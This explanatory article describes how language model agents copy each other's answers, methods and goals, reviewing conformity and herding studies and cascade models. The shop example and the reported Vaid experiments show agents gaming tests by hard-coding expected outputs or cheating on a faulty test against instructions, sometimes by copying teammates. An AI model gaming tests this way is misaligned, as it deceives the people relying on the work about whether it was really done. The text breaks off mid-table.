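# How language model agents copy each other's opinions, errors and goals

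## What it means for one agent to influence another

Influence between language model agents is the effect that one AI system's output has on what another writes or does. It became a practical concern when organisations began running these systems in groups instead of one at a time, so that they divide up a job, read each other's results and build on them. The agents in a group sometimes correct each other, but they sometimes also pass on a wrong answer, a bad habit or an objective that nobody assigned. It is harder than it looks to tell whether one agent has influenced another or the two merely resemble each other. Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from psychology experiments of the 1950s.

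### Agents and what they read

A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of this process. The model writes a plan and an action, such as a command to run a test. Ordinary software then carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that can read each other's messages, files or results.

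A model's context is all the text it receives as input when it produces its next output. This includes the developer's instructions, the task, the agent's own earlier steps, the output of its tools and any file it has opened. In ordinary use, the trained network does not change from one task to the next, so another agent can affect it only through text in its context.

Such text usually reaches another agent in one of four ways. An agent can send a direct message. It can add to a shared record, which is a file, chat or memory that collects the work of several agents and that they can all read. It can hand over code or notes to the agent that takes on the next stage. Or it can write to a memory file that a later session loads at the start. Three of these appear in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), which reports a large set of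 experiments on teams of coding agents. The shared record was a file in each agent's working directory that listed the code every teammate had submitted in the previous round, in most conditions labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Some teams also had a chat, and in one experiment a new agent started with only its predecessor's notes.

The routes of influence between agents overlap. For example, a chat that the whole team reads is also a shared record. The routes differ in how many agents they reach and how long their effect can last. A direct message may reach only one agent, while an entry in a shared record reaches every agent that opens the file. Code that one agent hands to another often comes without any explanation, so the second agent may build on a decision even though nothing in its context identifies it as one. A memory file can still influence agents after the session that produced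 it has ended.

### Opinions, methods and goals

Suppose an online shop shows customers the wrong delivery dates, and the company assigns three agents, all running the same model, to fix the code. Agent A has to fix the dates on the product pages and also make those pages load faster. Agent B has to fix the dates in the order history, and agent C those in the confirmation emails. Each agent records what it has done in a shared log.

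An opinion is a claim that an agent puts forward as true, or as the better choice. If A writes in the log that the fault lies in the conversion between time zones, and B, which had been looking at public holidays, then also reports time zones as the cause, B may have adopted A's opinion. A method is a way of getting a task done. Suppose A cannot get a test to pass, so it makes the code return the date the test expects, whatever the customer ordered. If B then does the same for its own failing test, it may have copied A's method, and this can happen while the two still disagree about where the fault lies. A goal is the outcome that an agent's steps serve. If only A has the job of making pages faster, but B leaves the wrong dates unfixed and starts to cut loading times, B is pursuing a goal that came from A.

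Methods and goals are easy to confuse because both show up as actions. One way to tell them apart is to block the action and see what the agent does next. An agent that has copied only a method will find another way to do its own task, while an agent that has adopted a goal will look for another way to reach that goal. For example, if B had adopted a new goal and could not shorten the code, it would try compressing images.

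### Four reasons for being alike

If the log shows A returning the expected date at 9:40, B at 10:05 and C at 10:30, copying is only one of at least four possible explanations, even though the sequence looks like something spreading.

The agents run on the same model, so they may share its habits, and C might have taken this shortcut even without A and B. They may also be responding to the same evidence. If the tests all expect delivery on 30 February, no honest repair can pass, and three agents working separately could arrive at the same trick. Or they may be following what they take to be instructions. They might have read in the company's briefing that whatever passes the tests will go live, and taken this as permission to do whatever passes. An entry by A could have the same effect if it read like an order ("return the expected date"). Finally, C may have taken the shortcut because it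 saw A or B do so.

Contagion here covers only the last case, in which an agent adopts a behavior, opinion or goal that it would not have adopted without seeing it in another agent. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction in their list of ways that multi-agent systems fail. They separate "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models break down on the same inputs, from "conformity bias", where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because cutting the links between agents won't remove a habit they all started with, and mixing in other models may not help much if the problem comes from a sentence in the briefing.

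### The exposure test

Researchers can test the last clause of that definition, "would not have otherwise", by running the same agent with and without sight of the other agent's output, keeping the task, tools and instructions the same. This comparison is cleaner than one using a human subject, who may remember the problem the second time. A single pair of runs still proves little, because models sample their output randomly and can respond differently under identical conditions. Researchers therefore need to run each condition many times and compare how often the agent gives the response in question.

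In the shop example, one would run C a hundred times with A's and B's log entries and a hundred times without them. If C returns the expected date in 72 runs with the entries and 70 without, the team is uniform and hardly anything has spread, even if the times in the log make it look otherwise. If the counts are 72 and 5, nearly all of C's agreement with A and B is due to contagion.

Real cases often lie in between. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that code could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When the shared record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, and from 44% to 96% for its newer gpt-5.6-luna. Because almost half of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated without seeing a cheat, the record can explain only the increase of 52 percentage points,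 compared with 77 for gpt-4.1. Comparing only the agents that saw a cheat would make the two models seem about equally prone to copying.

In the same experiments, 33% of 408 gpt-5.6-luna agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated in the first round, against 7% of agents working alone. The record was still empty in that round, so the team agents could not have copied the cheating from teammates. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that only the teams had been given, which said that a submission would count as accepted once it passed the tests they could see. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. The original comparison had therefore varied the sentence as well as the presence of teammates.

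The test shows that another agent's output made a difference, but not which feature of that output did. A teammate's entry may contain new evidence, such as an error message, and an agent that changes course after reading it has learned something but need not have copied anyone. Further versions can separate these effects, for example one that includes the error message but not the teammate's conclusion. The choice of comparison also matters. In one of Vaid's experiments, no agents cheated with an empty record, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though there was no cheating to copy. Testing for obedience requires another version, with an explicit statement that the entries are not instructions. When gpt-4.1 agents saw a header stating that the record was for information only, 80% still cheated, compared with 86% without the header, so most of them were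 probably not treating the record as an order.

### Asch's lines

Researchers were comparing exposed with unexposed judgments long before language models existed. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) sat a male college student in a classroom with a group of others, usually seven to nine, and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working with the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student spoke next to last, after hearing nearly all of them.

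Across 123 students, 36.8% of the answers in those 12 rounds were wrong. In a control group of 37 who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, 0.7% of answers were wrong. This group corresponds to the "without" runs in the exposure test, and it lets us attribute the errors to the majority rather than to poor eyesight. In the rounds where the majority answered correctly, the students made 3 errors in 738 answers.

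The conformity rate of about 32% that many later papers quote comes from Asch's first report, of 1951. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, cite it along with that report's finding that a single ally who gives the right answer cuts the rate to 5.5%. They also apply the method to language models, counting a trial as conformity only if the model abandons the answer it gives when alone. The effect has held up reasonably well in people. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average was 25%.

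Asch's results varied widely between students, which popular accounts tend to leave out. About a quarter of the students never gave in, while a slightly larger group went along with the majority in eight or more of the twelve rounds. Asch also objected to using "conformity" as an explanation because the word only restates the observation. It doesn't explain why a person who can see the right line names the wrong one.

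### Evidence and approval

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of influence. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality". For example, a person may doubt their own judgment when four others with good eyesight all see something differently. Normative influence is influence to conform to another's positive expectations, meaning expectations that it feels good to meet and bad to disappoint. A person under normative influence goes along with others to fit in, and may not believe what they say.

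To separate the two, they varied Asch's set-up with 101 students in New York. Over 24 rounds in which the majority was wrong, students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. When students sat behind partitions and answered by button instead of aloud, the average fell to 5.92. The partitions removed most of the risk of disapproval, but students could still treat other people's answers as evidence. Another fifteen students also answered behind partitions, but were told that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors even though the reward was for accuracy, apparently because they felt bound to a group. Seven of the fifteen mentioned such an obligation unprompted. Some students had not understood that their answers behind the partitions were anonymous, so the gap between 7.08 and 5.92 probably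 understates the normative part.

The concept of informational influence applies fairly easily to language models. An agent's output can depend on information in its context about what other agents know, and researchers can vary that information and measure the effect. Normative influence is harder to apply because its definition depends on feelings about approval and rejection, and nobody has established that a language model has such feelings. Deutsch and Gerard discussed machines as a source of influence, remarking that a measuring or computing machine might well sway a person's judgment, but that one could hardly call this a normative influence.

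Researchers can vary the wording of the prompt. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a preference and reported that others favoured the opposite fruit. The researchers then varied one sentence, which stated either that the ballot was secret or that each vote would be visible under the voter's name. Four of the six models sided with the others more often when the ballot was named. A sentence stating that the vote would count in a performance review had the same effect on five models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.1, which had barely reacted to the named ballot. Five also followed the others more often when the prompt stated that the others had inspected the room, which is a case of informational influence.

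This is good evidence that words about an audience or an evaluation change what a model writes, but weaker evidence of anything like a wish to belong. The "private preference" that the models gave up was itself a line in the prompt. Models also learn from human writing, in which people who vote under their own names often go along with the group, and developers then train them towards output that human raters prefer. Either could produce the pattern. Bito and colleagues also found that, in one of the models, the two kinds of sentence shift the network's internal activity in different directions through roughly its first 25 layers, but two sentences with different meanings might well do that anyway.

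Asking the model why it followed others doesn't help much either. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), a study of nine models, warns that a model's explanation, such as that it was weighing probabilities, may only echo the scientific prose it learned from. The study instead inferred motives from the models' choices. It found that the models mostly treated other people's decisions as evidence, but gave them too much weight when all the evidence was poor. It calls this excess "normative-like", and the "-like" is apt because a simple error in weighing evidence would look the same.

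## Conformity, or giving up a right answer to match the group

Suppose agent B in the online shop correctly suspects public holidays, but switches to blaming time zones after A and C both do. B has conformed, meaning it changed its answer to match the group's. Conformity can also help, since the group is sometimes right when the lone member is wrong. Most researchers have studied the harmful kind, which is easy to count on questions with a known answer.

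### Counting switches

The usual experiment is a form of the exposure test. A model answers a question alone, then again with the answers of several other participants written into the prompt. As Asch did, researchers normally script these peers and have them all agree. Comparing the two answers over many questions gives two rates:

harmful switch rate = (right alone, wrong with peers) ÷ (right alone)

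helpful switch rate = (wrong alone, right with peers) ÷ (wrong alone)

Soffer and colleagues count a switch as harmful only if the model adopts the majority's wrong answer, while other studies count a switch to any wrong answer. The stricter count is better evidence of copying, because a longer prompt might confuse a model and scatter its answers. Such confusion seems to explain only a small share of switches. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, collected more than a million responses from 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a model gave up a right answer, it switched to the one its peers had given in 84% to 89% of cases.

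Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, checked the same thing with a control group in which the scripted peers gave random wrong answers instead of one shared wrong answer. Adding more of these disagreeing peers hardly affected the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3-8B, whereas adding more unanimous ones lowered it considerably. So the peers' agreement lowered the accuracy, rather than the mere presence of wrong answers in the prompt.

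### BenchForm

An early systematic test was BenchForm, which Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. It consists of 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language, which they put to 11 models under five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: six peers first give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: six peers first give the same wrong answer.
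- Trust: the peers answer correctly in several earlier rounds, then all give a wrong answer in the last one.
- Doubt: the peers answer wrongly in the earlier rounds, then all give the right answer in the last one.

Across the largest models in five series, the harmful switch rate averaged 23.5% under Wrong Guidance and 31.3% under Trust. A record of good answers therefore made the peers somewhat more persuasive on average, even though nobody told the models those answers were correct. The effect varied widely. The rate rose from 14.7% to 44.4% for Llama 3 70B but fell from 39.7% to 28.4% for Google's Gemma 2.

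The Doubt protocol produced the highest average, 47.2%, which Weng and colleagues also report as a conformity rate. That label is questionable because the peers give the right answer in the last round of the protocol, so a model that answers wrongly has disagreed with the group. The result is better read as distrust. Under this protocol, Llama 3.1 8B missed 91.2% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own.

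The other rates for the Qwen2 models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and the Llama models were as follows, in per cent. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in its network.

| Model | Right to wrong, Wrong Guidance | Right to wrong, Trust | Wrong to right, Correct Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 56.1 |
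| Llama 3 8B | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 29.0 |

Qwen2 7B almost always agreed with the group, whether the group was right or wrong. Qwen2 72B gave up far fewer right answers, and the larger Llama models also mostly gave up fewer than the smallest ones. Weng and colleagues asked two of the models to explain answers that the group had swayed. Llama 3 70B's explanations mentioned the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in 7 of 260, which is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of its answers.

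### Weakly held answers

The best predictor of whether a model switches its answer is its initial confidence. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability the model gave its chosen option before any peers appeared. Confidence was clearly higher on questions where the model never switched, however many peers opposed it, than on those where it switched at least once. For Llama-3-8B, they also compared 57 exam subjects from the MMLU question set. The model tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of -0.777 between accuracy and conformity.

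Soffer and colleagues found much the same with twelve open-weight models and nine tasks, which ranged from a text version of Asch's line test to logic puzzles. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave up 13.3% of their right answers on average. The six models that could solve at least 70% of the questions alone gave up 10.4%. Both figures are well below the roughly 32% that Asch first reported for people. Each model tended to conform most on the hardest tasks, judged by how badly the other eleven models did on them.

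This helps explain the advantage of larger models. In Soffer and colleagues' data, size strongly predicted how many questions a model could solve but did not reliably predict conformity directly. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses at a time, but models with higher accuracy conformed less on MMLU, with a correlation of -0.64. A big model probably resists its peers because it knows more answers, so it is likely to give way on questions that are hard for it.

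Some of the right answers that models give up were lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time and has no basis for keeping its answer when peers disagree. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses could make up 12% of the right answers on MMLU and as much as 57% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Against four unanimous peers, the models gave up 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU and 54.8% on GPQA. The rates fell to 14.7% and 34.4% when the researchers counted only answers that the models had already kept against a single wrong peer. That filter also removes answers that weren't guesses but that one peer could change, so the rate excluding only guesses is probably between the two figures for each test.

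### When a model should yield

Switching answers can be reasonable, since it often makes sense to change your mind when several well-informed people disagree with you. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much their disagreement should change your confidence.

Take a question with two possible answers. The model is 60% sure of A, which leaves 40% for B. Three peers all answer B, and each of them is right 70% of the time. Suppose first that they worked independently, so that one peer's mistake makes another's no more likely. If B is correct, the chance that all three say B is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If A is correct, all three must have made a mistake, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Bayes' rule weighs these by the model's starting probabilities:

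P(B given three independent votes) = (0.4 × 0.343) ÷ (0.4 × 0.343 + 0.6 × 0.027) ≈ 0.89

The model should therefore switch to B and be about 89% sure of it. If it refused, it would be ignoring good evidence.

Now suppose the three peers are copies of one system and always make the same mistakes. Once the first has answered B, the other two are certain to follow, and their votes carry no further information. The three votes count as one:

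P(B given three copies) = (0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.61

B is still slightly ahead, so a model forced to choose would pick it, but with little confidence. The difference between independent peers and copies is larger for a model that starts out more confident in A. A model facing three independent peers should keep A only if it began more than about 93% sure, while one facing three copies should keep A if it began more than 70% sure. A model that is 80% sure should therefore switch to B when the peers are independent and keep A when they are copies, although the text in its context might be identical in the two cases.

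The calculation assumes that the model's own 60% is a fair estimate and that its errors are unrelated to those of its peers. If the peers also share the model's blind spots, their agreement with each other is even weaker evidence.

In the experiments, the peers are wrong on every question that counts towards the harmful switch rate, and the model cannot know this. A perfectly rational model that believed its peers were usually right would give up some correct answers, and the researchers would score each one as a failure. Yielding is reasonable if the peers' answers, given their reliability and independence, outweigh the model's own grounds, and a defect otherwise. The harmful switch rate alone does not distinguish these cases, but researchers can check whether models respond to the features that ought to matter. Models yield more when they are less sure, as they should, but they are much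 worse at judging whom to believe.

### Labels that change a model's answer

Soffer and colleagues tested this by telling each model which model family it belonged to and labelling its peers as either members of the same family or GPT models from OpenAI. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their training. The conformity rate was 13.3% without labels. It fell to 6.9% when the peers were labelled as OpenAI models and rose to 16.4% when they were labelled as members of the model's own family, though the rise was not statistically significant.

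Under Bayes' rule, this is backwards. Relatives are more likely to share errors with each other and with the model itself, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among outsiders. The same pattern appeared when Soffer and colleagues divided participants into a "Group Blue" and a "Group Green" without giving any reason. Conformity was 16.4% with the model's own colour and 4.2% with the other. Colour gives no information about accuracy, so a low opinion of GPT's quality can't explain this difference.

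In people, one ally who gives the right answer greatly weakens the majority's influence. In these twelve models, an ally with no group label made almost no difference to average conformity (14.1%, against 13.3% without an ally). When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%.

Labels that claim merit also affect conformity. When the model itself was not assigned to a group, describing the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing the majority as lacking that credential lowered conformity to 6.2%. A credential could be relevant evidence, but this one was a few unverified words in the prompt, which anyone able to write to the agents could add.

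In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave some peers job titles such as "team leader" or "research director". Giving a title to one member of a unanimous group had a small effect, about as large for a wrong answer as for a right one. It raised harmful switches, to a wrong answer, from 62.9% to 65.0% and helpful switches, to a right one, from 51.5% to 54.0%. The increase was larger when the group was split, with the titled peers backing one answer and the rest of the six backing another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to their answer more often, by about 30 percentage points if it was right and 28 if it was wrong. This increase overstates the effect of titles, because each extra title also moved a vote to that side, turning a minority of one into a majority of five.

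How peers phrase their answers has a less consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues found that confident wording made peers more persuasive to four small models. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger study, stating high certainty made peers less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models. Giving a one-line reason made them slightly more persuasive on average. The reasons supported wrong answers, but they gave the models something to check.

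### Misleading and correcting

Conformity is more of a worry because groups spread errors more easily than they correct them. Qu and colleagues compared the two effects in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 questions. In their baseline group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Compared with this baseline, a unanimous wrong group raised harmful switches (right to wrong) from 15.6% to 62.9%, while a unanimous right group raised helpful switches (wrong to right) only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

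They suggest two explanations. The peers gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model give up a correct answer but not enough to help it with a problem it could not solve. The questions a model gets wrong at first are also probably harder.

The choice of baseline also explains part of the gap. In the divided group, the right answer had three votes and each wrong answer had one, so this baseline already helped correct models and left less room for improvement. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost equally often when they were wrong (95.5% of cases) and when they were right (98.2%). Measured from the divided group, though, its harmful switches rose by 91 points and its helpful ones by only 43. The other three models were easier to mislead than to correct even without the baseline comparison. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, gave up 79.6% of its right answers but only 59.0%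 of its wrong ones.

Other studies found the opposite. Six of the seven models in the BenchForm table corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they gave up right ones. Hussain and Nielbo's models did the same on average, with rates of 59.6% against 22.8% on MMLU and 70.0% against 54.8% on GPQA. One would expect this if models are less confident when they are wrong. Some small models do seem easier to mislead than to correct under some conditions, but this should not be taken as a general rule.

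Switching answers can leave a group worse off even when its agents correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandon right ones, because a capable agent has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right alone, and its peers contradict it every time. If it abandons 30% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones, it loses 24 right answers and gains 12. A similar imbalance may explain a result in *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied real groups of five agents solving school maths problems. Agents that read two others' work went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

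### The objection that the experiments are artificial

These results may exaggerate the problem. Real agents rarely meet six peers who all give the same wrong answer without arguing for it, and they seldom have to reply with a single letter.

Soffer and colleagues defend the scripts on the ground that a language model receives everything as text, so it can't tell a scripted answer from the same answer given by a live agent. This is a good defense of using scripts to measure how a model reacts to a unanimous error, but it doesn't show how often a real group would make one. The published rates all assume that the group is already unanimously wrong.

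The evidence is mixed on whether forced choices inflate conformity. Hussain and Nielbo also tested models on short factual questions without answer options. The models gave up 71.0% of their right answers, more than on either multiple-choice set, so the effect doesn't depend on multiple choice. The higher rate may be due to difficulty rather than format, because the facts were obscure and the models knew only 9.4% of them on their own. Forbidding models to reason does seem to inflate conformity. When Soffer and colleagues let models explain their reasoning before answering, conformity fell from 13.3% to 6.7%.

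Seemingly trivial details of the set-up can matter even more. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted peers contradict a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on factual questions it had just answered correctly. The model gave in on 8% of the questions when its earlier answer was visible in the transcript, and on 89% when that answer was replaced with the words "(answer submitted)". Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in view while Soffer and colleagues removed it, so rates from different studies should not be compared as if they measured a fixed trait.

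Ni and Zou mainly asked whether an agent that gives in has changed more than its stated answer. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. If the peers all answer "Rome", a model that goes along with them might still be computing "Spain" internally. They used a technique that translates a network's internal activity into words, and found traces of the original middle step in all four models they tested, even with the earlier answer hidden. This suggests that agents in a group can agree less than their stated answers imply. It does not show that a model secretly believes "Madrid", since the model may work out "Spain" just by reading the question.

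Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*. They let groups of three agents discuss a logic puzzle freely and compared them with 500 human group chats. The agents followed majorities more than people did. In groups made up of a single small model, Qwen3-4B, 78.7% of the agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, compared with 19.6% of the humans. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, only 12.2% did. Discussion still raised the average score in every type of group.

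Not all of that loss is conformity. In 543 of the groups, all three agents began with the right answer, so there was no wrong answer to copy at the start, yet in about a third of these groups at least one agent ended up with a worse answer. Some agents evidently abandon a correct answer on their own. A before-and-after comparison will count this as group influence unless the experiment also includes a run in which the agent reconsiders alone.

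Most of these experiments used small or older models. The best evidence on current models comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled in each blank 100 times, to show which words it produced by itself. It then chose among two of those words and two fillers, both with and without being told that ten others had all picked whichever of the two words it chose less often.

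The group's word gained 49 percentage points on average. If the model had never produced that word itself, the gain over its favourite was 30 points for a word close to the favourite in meaning, 24 for one somewhat further away, and zero for one that clearly changed the sense of the sentence. Several words can reasonably fill such a blank, so most of these switches did not involve giving up a right answer. The words with zero gain are the closest equivalent here to Asch's wrong line. Current models seem to conform when the group's answer is one they might have given anyway. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could still lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, but they have not tested this.

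## Herding, or following earlier choices until private evidence is lost

Herding occurs when agents choose in turn and one sets aside its own evidence to follow earlier choices. Each agent has some evidence of its own and can see what its predecessors chose, but not the evidence behind their choices. Its choice then joins the record that the next agent reads, so the agents create the majority themselves. In the conformity experiments, an agent gave up an answer it already had when a group disagreed, and the researcher usually scripted the majority. Each agent in a herd may be acting reasonably even when the sequence ends up with the wrong answer.

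### The information cascade model

Two economics papers from 1992 showed how this can happen: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. The example below is close to the basic one in the second paper.

Agents choose between options A and B, one after another. One option is correct, and both are equally likely at the start. Each agent receives a private signal, which is evidence only it can see, and which points to the correct option 70% of the time. The signals are independent. Each agent also sees all earlier choices and picks the option more likely to be correct given those choices and its own signal. If the evidence balances exactly, it flips a coin.

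Suppose A is correct. The first agent has only its signal, so it chooses A with probability 0.7. The second agent can work out the first one's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and it flips a coin. This gives:

P(both choose A) = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

P(both choose B) = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh as if it were the first.

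Suppose the first two agents both chose A, but the third agent's signal points to B. Its signal cancels out the first agent's. The second agent's choice is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin flip, but it still favors A. After a first choice of A, the second agent picks A with probability 0.85 if A is correct and 0.65 if B is correct. The odds are therefore 0.85 to 0.65 in favor of A, a probability of about 57%, and the third agent chooses A despite its signal. It would also have chosen A with the opposite signal, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it.

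This is an information cascade, which *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines as the point where an agent's decision no longer depends on its private signal. (Network researchers also call the spread of a shared post a cascade, as in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), but that kind need not involve any private evidence.) After ten agents, the chance that no cascade has started is only 0.04%. In the long run, the share of sequences that lock into the wrong option is:

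0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.25

An agent acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a long line of agents does only slightly better than one. If 101 agents each voted on their own signal without seeing the others' votes, the majority would be wrong in about one in 77,000 such votes.

Each follower chooses sensibly when it joins the cascade, because it is then right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if it followed its own signal. But this hurts later agents, who never learn what that signal was.

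A cascade is also easier to overturn than it looks. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes that a rational agent counts only the choices made before the cascade began. An agent that sees a hundred choices of A in a row should therefore be about 75% sure of A, the same as after the first two. If it had a signal for B that was right 80% of the time, it should choose B. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, state the general condition. Agents ignore their signals once the probability that anyone could work out from the record is further from 50% than the reliability of a signal. In this example that probability is about 75% and a signal is 70% reliable, so agents ignore their signals.

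The coin flips make wrong cascades more common because they hide some of the second agent's evidence. If agents instead follow their own signal when the evidence balances, the first two choices reveal both signals, and the share of wrong cascades falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 16%.

### Agents that trade in turn

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee, is the closest test of the cascade model on language models. They had four language models trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. The agents took turns, saw the earlier trades, and received private signals that were right 70% of the time. In one version the price stayed at 50 whatever anyone did, which makes it essentially the cascade model. Once purchases outnumbered sales by two, or the reverse, an agent should have ignored its signal. This was the case in about a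 third of decisions, yet the agents followed their signals more than 99% of the time.

In two versions of the experiment with a moving price, the models followed their private signals in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for 32 finance professionals in an earlier experiment. In about two thirds of their written explanations, the models valued the asset from the private signal alone, which matches their trades.

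When the prompt stated that herding was optimal, the models herded in most of the cases where it was profitable. In the version of the game where herding was profitable most often, these instructions raised expected earnings from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Without the instructions, the agents gave up profit by ignoring each other, but someone who read a long series of their trades could recover nearly every signal, which is impossible once a cascade has begun.

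### Agents that recommend songs

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found strong herding in a different task. They generated 48 songs and asked 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, to choose which to recommend. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and recommended any number of the four. For each model, one population worked without seeing other agents' choices, to measure each song's own appeal. In another 16 populations of 720 agents each, the agents acted one after another and could see how often their predecessors had recommended each song. Half of these populations also saw the songs sorted by popularity.

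All 16 populations started from zero with the same songs, so when a song succeeded in one and failed in another, the difference was largely due to chance. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal did for 12 of the 13 models when lists were unsorted, and for all 13 when they were sorted.

Hashemi and colleagues compared this with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. People also followed early favourites, but later downloads moved back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 populations. The models showed no reliable correction, and their average change was close to zero with sorted lists. People heard the music and decided how many songs to try, while the models read lyrics and always tried four, so these differences in the task may explain some of the contrast.

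Models that reason before answering herded less, and so did models with higher scores on general benchmarks. When the lists were sorted, GPT-5's recommendations deviated from the songs' own appeal about as much as people's did, while those of the small Gemma 3 4B deviated more than eight times as much. Stronger models may therefore herd less on simple tasks, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks and explicit pressure could offset this.

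In the song experiment, unlike in the cascade model, agents failed to collect evidence rather than overriding evidence they already had. Each agent could read only 4 of the 48 songs, and the counts affected which ones it picked, so an unpopular song might never be read. The distortion shrank but did not disappear when agents could open 12 songs. Agents that choose which files or search results to open from a list sorted by earlier agents' choices are in a similar position. The experiment has no correct song, so it measures how much the outcome depends on early choices rather than how often the agents are wrong.

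*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on agents that assess applications in sequence, reports that large models agreed in over 99.9% of cases and corrected errors in under 0.1%. It attributes this to later agents following the first one's decision. But the agreement rate alone does not establish a cascade, since the agents might have agreed even if each had judged independently.

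### Whether agents weigh evidence as the model assumes

The cascade model assumes that agents use Bayes' rule to weigh each earlier choice as evidence, and discount choices that were themselves copies. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language model agents that learn from each other by Bayes' rule must herd after a finite number of steps. Whether real agents herd depends on how closely they follow the rule.

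*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* directly estimated the weights that models give to evidence. Each of its nine models received one private signal and the choices of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how reliable each source was. A weight of 1 means the model used the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

| Reliability of each source | Weight on own signal | Weight on each adviser's choice |
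|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

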